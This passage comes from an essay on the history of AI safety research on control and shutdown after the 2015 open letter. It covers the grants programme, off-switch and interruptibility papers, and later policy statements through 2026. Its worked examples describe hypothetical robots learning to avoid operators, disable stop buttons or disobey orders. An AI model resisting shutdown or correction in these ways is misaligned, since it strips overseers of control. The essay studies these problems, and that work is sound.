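Other coverage was calmer. The Guardian's *Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'* (2015) accurately described a request for work on the social benefits of AI as well as its capabilities. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained in *Rise of the Machines* (2015) about "harrowing headlines" and called the enslavement of people by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction".

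The strongest protest came from Popular Science, whose writer accused journalists of lying about a "pretty bloodless" letter and criticized CNET and the BBC for quoting none of the researchers involved. The criticism was fair about the letter itself, but the writer also treated superintelligence as a topic the organizers had included for completeness, although long-term control is the longest of the attachment's eight technical passages. After Musk announced his donation, Popular Science added an update in which the writer admitted having "underplayed" the institute's interest in the subject.

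At first, the Future of Life Institute did not say whose reading of the letter was correct. Galef ended the institute's announcement by listing thirteen outlets as sample coverage, including CNET, the BBC, Live Science, The Verge and Popular Science, without commenting on their accuracy.

### "Anti-AI" and the search for common ground

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark answered their critics in the conclusion of the published version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. They wrote that people had called the agenda, and the concerns behind it, "anti-AI", and they vigorously contested the description. They argued that more capable AI will have more impact on society, and that AI researchers have a duty to make that impact beneficial. Studying why a robot might disable its stop button does not make someone opposed to AI, just as studying why bridges collapse does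 not make a civil engineer opposed to bridges.

The reply defends the authors' motives but not the shutdown argument, which a reader could reject while agreeing about researchers' duties. In *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, the Future of Life Institute took a similar line against the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, writing that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to let it continue by keeping AI beneficial. That fairly described the 2015 letter but not everything the institute did later, since in 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

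Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a threat to human existence and people such as Oren Etzioni, who felt that one-sided news coverage was giving the field a bad name. That aim explains why the letter was mild and the argument about shutdown went in an attachment. Etzioni and Yudkowsky could both sign a sentence about AI doing what people want, and nobody had to endorse the attachment line by line.

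The document was very successful at attracting signatures, and most of the ways signatories read it are compatible. Dietterich and Horvitz, for example, more or less believed that bugs and job losses were more urgent than superintelligence, that newspapers had exaggerated, and that someone should still find out how to build machines that accept correction.

The open letter left little record of what most signatories thought about shutdown. About ten of the 110 or so earliest signatories had written about why a machine might resist being switched off or how to prevent that, either in the priorities document or in works it cites. The signatures of LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis show that they wanted research on robust and beneficial AI, but not whether any of them expected a machine such as a delivery robot to resist being switched off.

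## What the control heading funded and how later priority lists used it

The grants programme that followed the open letter is better evidence of what researchers would work on than their signatures are. Applicants had to propose a project and a budget, while researchers could sign the letter without planning to work on any of the attached research priorities. After Elon Musk promised $10 million, the Future of Life Institute asked for first proposals by 1 March 2015.

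The Future of Life Institute took much of its call for proposals, the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), from the priorities document. The call's examples of computer science topics are verification, validity, security and control, with the definitions from that document. It also includes the document's questions for verification and validity, but omits the one for control, "can I fix it?" The law and ethics topics include whether some autonomous systems must remain under human control. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) describes the priorities document as "the basis" for the programme.

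The institute's funding rules could be expected to favour research on long-term control. They gave priority to research on keeping AI robust and beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", and to near-term work likely to be a first step towards that goal. The institute set no fixed shares for each field, but expected about half of the money to go to computer science.

### Where the money went

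Nearly 300 teams applied, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), and 37 won grants. Applicants had asked for a total of $105 million. The Future of Life Institute's figures for what it awarded vary. Its annual reports give $7.1 million, its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million, and the 37 amounts it listed add up to $6,704,830. Musk paid for most of this, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that GiveWell helped create, contributed $1,186,000.

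The table groups the winning projects by main aim, based on their titles and the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute did not sort them by heading.

| Heading | Projects | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | $784,213 | 12% |
| Validity | 13 | $2,374,138 | 35% |
| Security | 2 | $148,532 | 2% |
| Control | 5 | $816,918 | 12% |
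| None of the four (economics, law, policy, forecasting, training) | 12 | $2,581,029 | 38% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Dietterich received $200,000 to study how systems can act safely in situations their designers never anticipated. This work falls mainly under validity, but his systems would also request human help. Adrian Weller of Cambridge received $50,000 to study AI agents that police other AI agents, which is close to the tripwires that the longer survey discusses under security. Counting both grants as control would raise control's share to 16%. Validity also includes $200,000 for Daniel Weld to return to the subject of his 1994 paper with Etzioni, which was about planning programs that can't distinguish good side effects from bad ones.

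The five control projects differ a good deal.

- **Weapons.** Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons requires, and to build a public database of semi-autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 was to pass the results to diplomats.
- **Other machines.** Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for three workshops on keeping autonomous systems safe and controllable. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 for robots that explain their decisions, so that people can question and correct them.
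- **Oversight without constant involvement.** Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have decided if asked.
- **Correction.** Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for work on aligning superintelligence, including better models of corrigible agents.

Christiano wrote that human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable, and his project addressed this problem. For example, if one person operates 20 delivery robots, a robot that can predict the operator's answer doesn't need to ask, which leaves the operator free to deal with a tram crossing. But the robot will sometimes predict wrongly, and it may have to predict decisions on matters too complex for the operator to judge without help. Christiano proposed to study both difficulties.

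Only Fallenstein's project explicitly addressed systems with a reason to resist correction, and this was one of its three main aims. The other two were to develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about and to study cooperation between agents. If a third of the grant went to work on corrigible agents, that work received about $83,000, or 1.2% of the programme's funding.

The most likely explanation is that few researchers applied. Verification and machine learning were established fields, with laboratories that could write a proposal in six weeks. Hardly anyone was working on shutdown, and Fallenstein had co-written the main paper on it. Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed the programme a year and a half later and worried about projects that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue what the researchers would have done anyway. This was less of a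 risk for shutdown, since almost nobody had existing work on it to relabel.

The people who ran the programme were also close to the priorities document. Dewey helped administer the grants and later joined Open Philanthropy. Russell received $342,727, the largest of the 32 ordinary project grants. Dietterich, Rossi and Selman, who had commented on a draft of the document, also received grants. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and such overlaps would have been hard to avoid in so small a field. But they make the programme a poor test of whether independent researchers found the document's topics worthwhile.

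### What the control projects produced

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists six papers from that year under Fallenstein's grant, none of them about corrigible agents. Most are about logic, for example how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it hasn't yet proved. This work is relevant to the Gödel obstacle for self-modifying systems, which the priorities document classifies under verification.

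Jessica Taylor's paper on "quantilizers" is the most relevant to control in this group. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10% of a set of ordinary actions. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 ordinary plans for its round, all equally common, and the highest-scoring one involves reserving every charging point in the neighbourhood. A maximizer would always choose that plan, while a quantilizer picking from the best 100 would choose it 1% of the time. This is a way of limiting what a system does in pursuit of its goal, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discussed under "domestic" goals, but it gives the robot no particular reason to accept a stop command.

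Veloso's grant produced two papers on robots that describe their journeys in words and can be set to give different kinds of description. An operator who learns why a robot took a certain street can correct its map as well as stop the robot. The list has no papers under the grants to Roff, Wallach or Christiano, but it covers only part of the time these projects could run, which was up to three years.

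The grants' first paper on interrupting a machine was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. The institute lists it under Bostrom's $1.5 million grant for a policy centre, a project outside all four headings. The paper is about reinforcement learners, systems that learn by trial and error.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for a round that goes past a school and 7 for one that doesn't. If the operator stops half of the rounds past the school, and each stopped round scores 0, the average for that route drops to 5. The robot then learns to go the other way, and so in effect to avoid its operator. Armstrong and Orseau showed how to make some learners disregard the interruptions, so that the robot would still value the school route at 10 and have nothing to gain by avoiding the operator. But the robot then learns nothing from being stopped,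 so if the operator stops it because children are crossing the road, it will set off past the school again the next day.

Open Philanthropy's staff did not publish assessments of named projects, so readers can't tell from their review whether the control grants were good value. The staff thought that without Open Philanthropy's money, about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded, or others would have received less. Six of those eight seemed to be going fairly well. The staff were also surprised by how small the grants were. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the staff would expect one graduate student to cost.

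The letter also had some influence on public funding. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The resulting call was for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves, which is useful for control but doesn't address resistance to shutdown.

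### Russell's off-switch game

Russell's grant was for "value alignment", which belongs under validity, and its abstract does not mention shutdown. The abstract proposed a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which a person and a machine cooperate. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published this version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model the person and the robot have the same objective, but only the person knows it, so the robot must learn it from the person's actions.

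In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the person would seem to do best by making two staples. But the robot would take that as a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items to signal their preferences more clearly and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

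Pressing a stop button can also convey information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose a delivery robot assigns a 60% chance that its owner would welcome a shortcut across the garden, making it worth 10, and a 40% chance that the owner would hate it, making it worth −10. Taking the shortcut at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the owner always chooses correctly, the owner will allow the shortcut only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. Utility indifference, by contrast, could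 at best leave an agent with no preference either way.

But owners make mistakes. The table shows how often the owner can choose wrongly before the robot does better by ignoring the switch, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

| Robot's confidence that the shortcut is welcome | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who never errs | Robot waits if the owner errs less than |
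|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never waits for an owner who can err |

The robot defers as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

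Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's good sense. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if presses were random. If the person is a toddler who presses buttons at random, π′ is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result and write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an unaccompanied toddler "a big red off switch".

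A robot with no idea what its owner wants is of little use, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty also does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. The game is also limited in that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what the owner wants and then decide for itself.

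Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives many orders. They proved that a robot with a correct model of a fallible person does better by acting on that person's preferences than by following every order. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The robot therefore moves down the rows of the table above as it learns.

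Disobedience is fine if the robot's model of what people care about is right. But a robot might assume that its owner cares only about speed and the number of parcels, in some proportion. Waiting while a funeral passes is not the best choice under any such proportion, so the robot will disobey an order to wait. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something people care about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors is more obedient. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

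Others have since relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with people who can't see everything the robot sees. The robot may then have reason to avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational, because it knows something relevant that the person doesn't.

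This work moved the shutdown problem from control towards validity, because it made the button's reliability depend on how well the robot understands what the person wants. But it also gave the robot a positive reason to keep the button working.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *The Off-Switch Game* both list the Future of Life Institute among several funders. The programme therefore supported more shutdown research than the 12% in the first table suggests, but mostly through grants for other topics.

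### Where later lists put shutdown and human control

The institute's next large conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, drew about 160 people, twice as many as San Juan. Richard Mallah, who had contributed to the twelve-page priorities document in 2015, prepared a map of the field as part of the same effort. According to the Future of Life Institute, the map arranged hundreds of technical topics in a hierarchy and included nearly 500 references.

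The conference's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23. Under the one headed "Human Control", people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. This is control in the short-term sense, about which decisions reach a person. It doesn't cover taking a decision back. If an owner freely hands deliveries over to a robot and then can't stop it, the principle is still met, because the owner chose to delegate. Under another principle, systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures, but none of the 23 mentions a system that resists shutdown.

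Jacob Steinhardt, the signatory who had published his own classification in 2015, co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has four headings, which are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It has no control heading and divides that material between monitoring and alignment. Monitoring includes helping operators notice that something is wrong, which covers the drowsy operator. Alignment includes giving a system objectives that don't set it against its operators, which covers the robot that disconnects its own stop button.

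Control returned as a main heading in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), to which Russell and Tegmark both contributed. The paper divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control, with validation and verification in the second area. It defines control as monitoring systems and intervening once they are in use, which is very close to the 2015 definition. But control now extends beyond an operator and a machine to include monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and making society more resilient.

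By 2025, priorities had become much more finely divided. For a survey that year by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on reliability and security. They gave high ratings to tests that give early warning of dangerous abilities. Developers can use such tests to find out when they need better control, but the tests don't provide it.

The word "control" has also acquired another meaning. "AI control" now often refers to research on limiting the harm an AI model could do even if it were working against its developers.

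### Control as a political demand

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter asked for research on control alongside the development of AI, so a company could build a more capable system while others looked for ways to correct it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably".

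The statement does not define "controllably", but the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 is more specific. It calls for powerful AI systems to have off switches and opposes designs that could resist shutdown. The 2015 control heading had the same two parts, a control that people can reach and a machine that doesn't interfere with it. An inspector could check fairly easily for an off switch, but could check for resistance only with tests that give a system a reason to resist.

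On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

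The "always" in Burnham's principle is much stronger than the priorities document's "may be desirable." The principle will have to allow some exceptions if it is to cover both a self-driving car's emergency brakes and a system that could improve itself without human direction.
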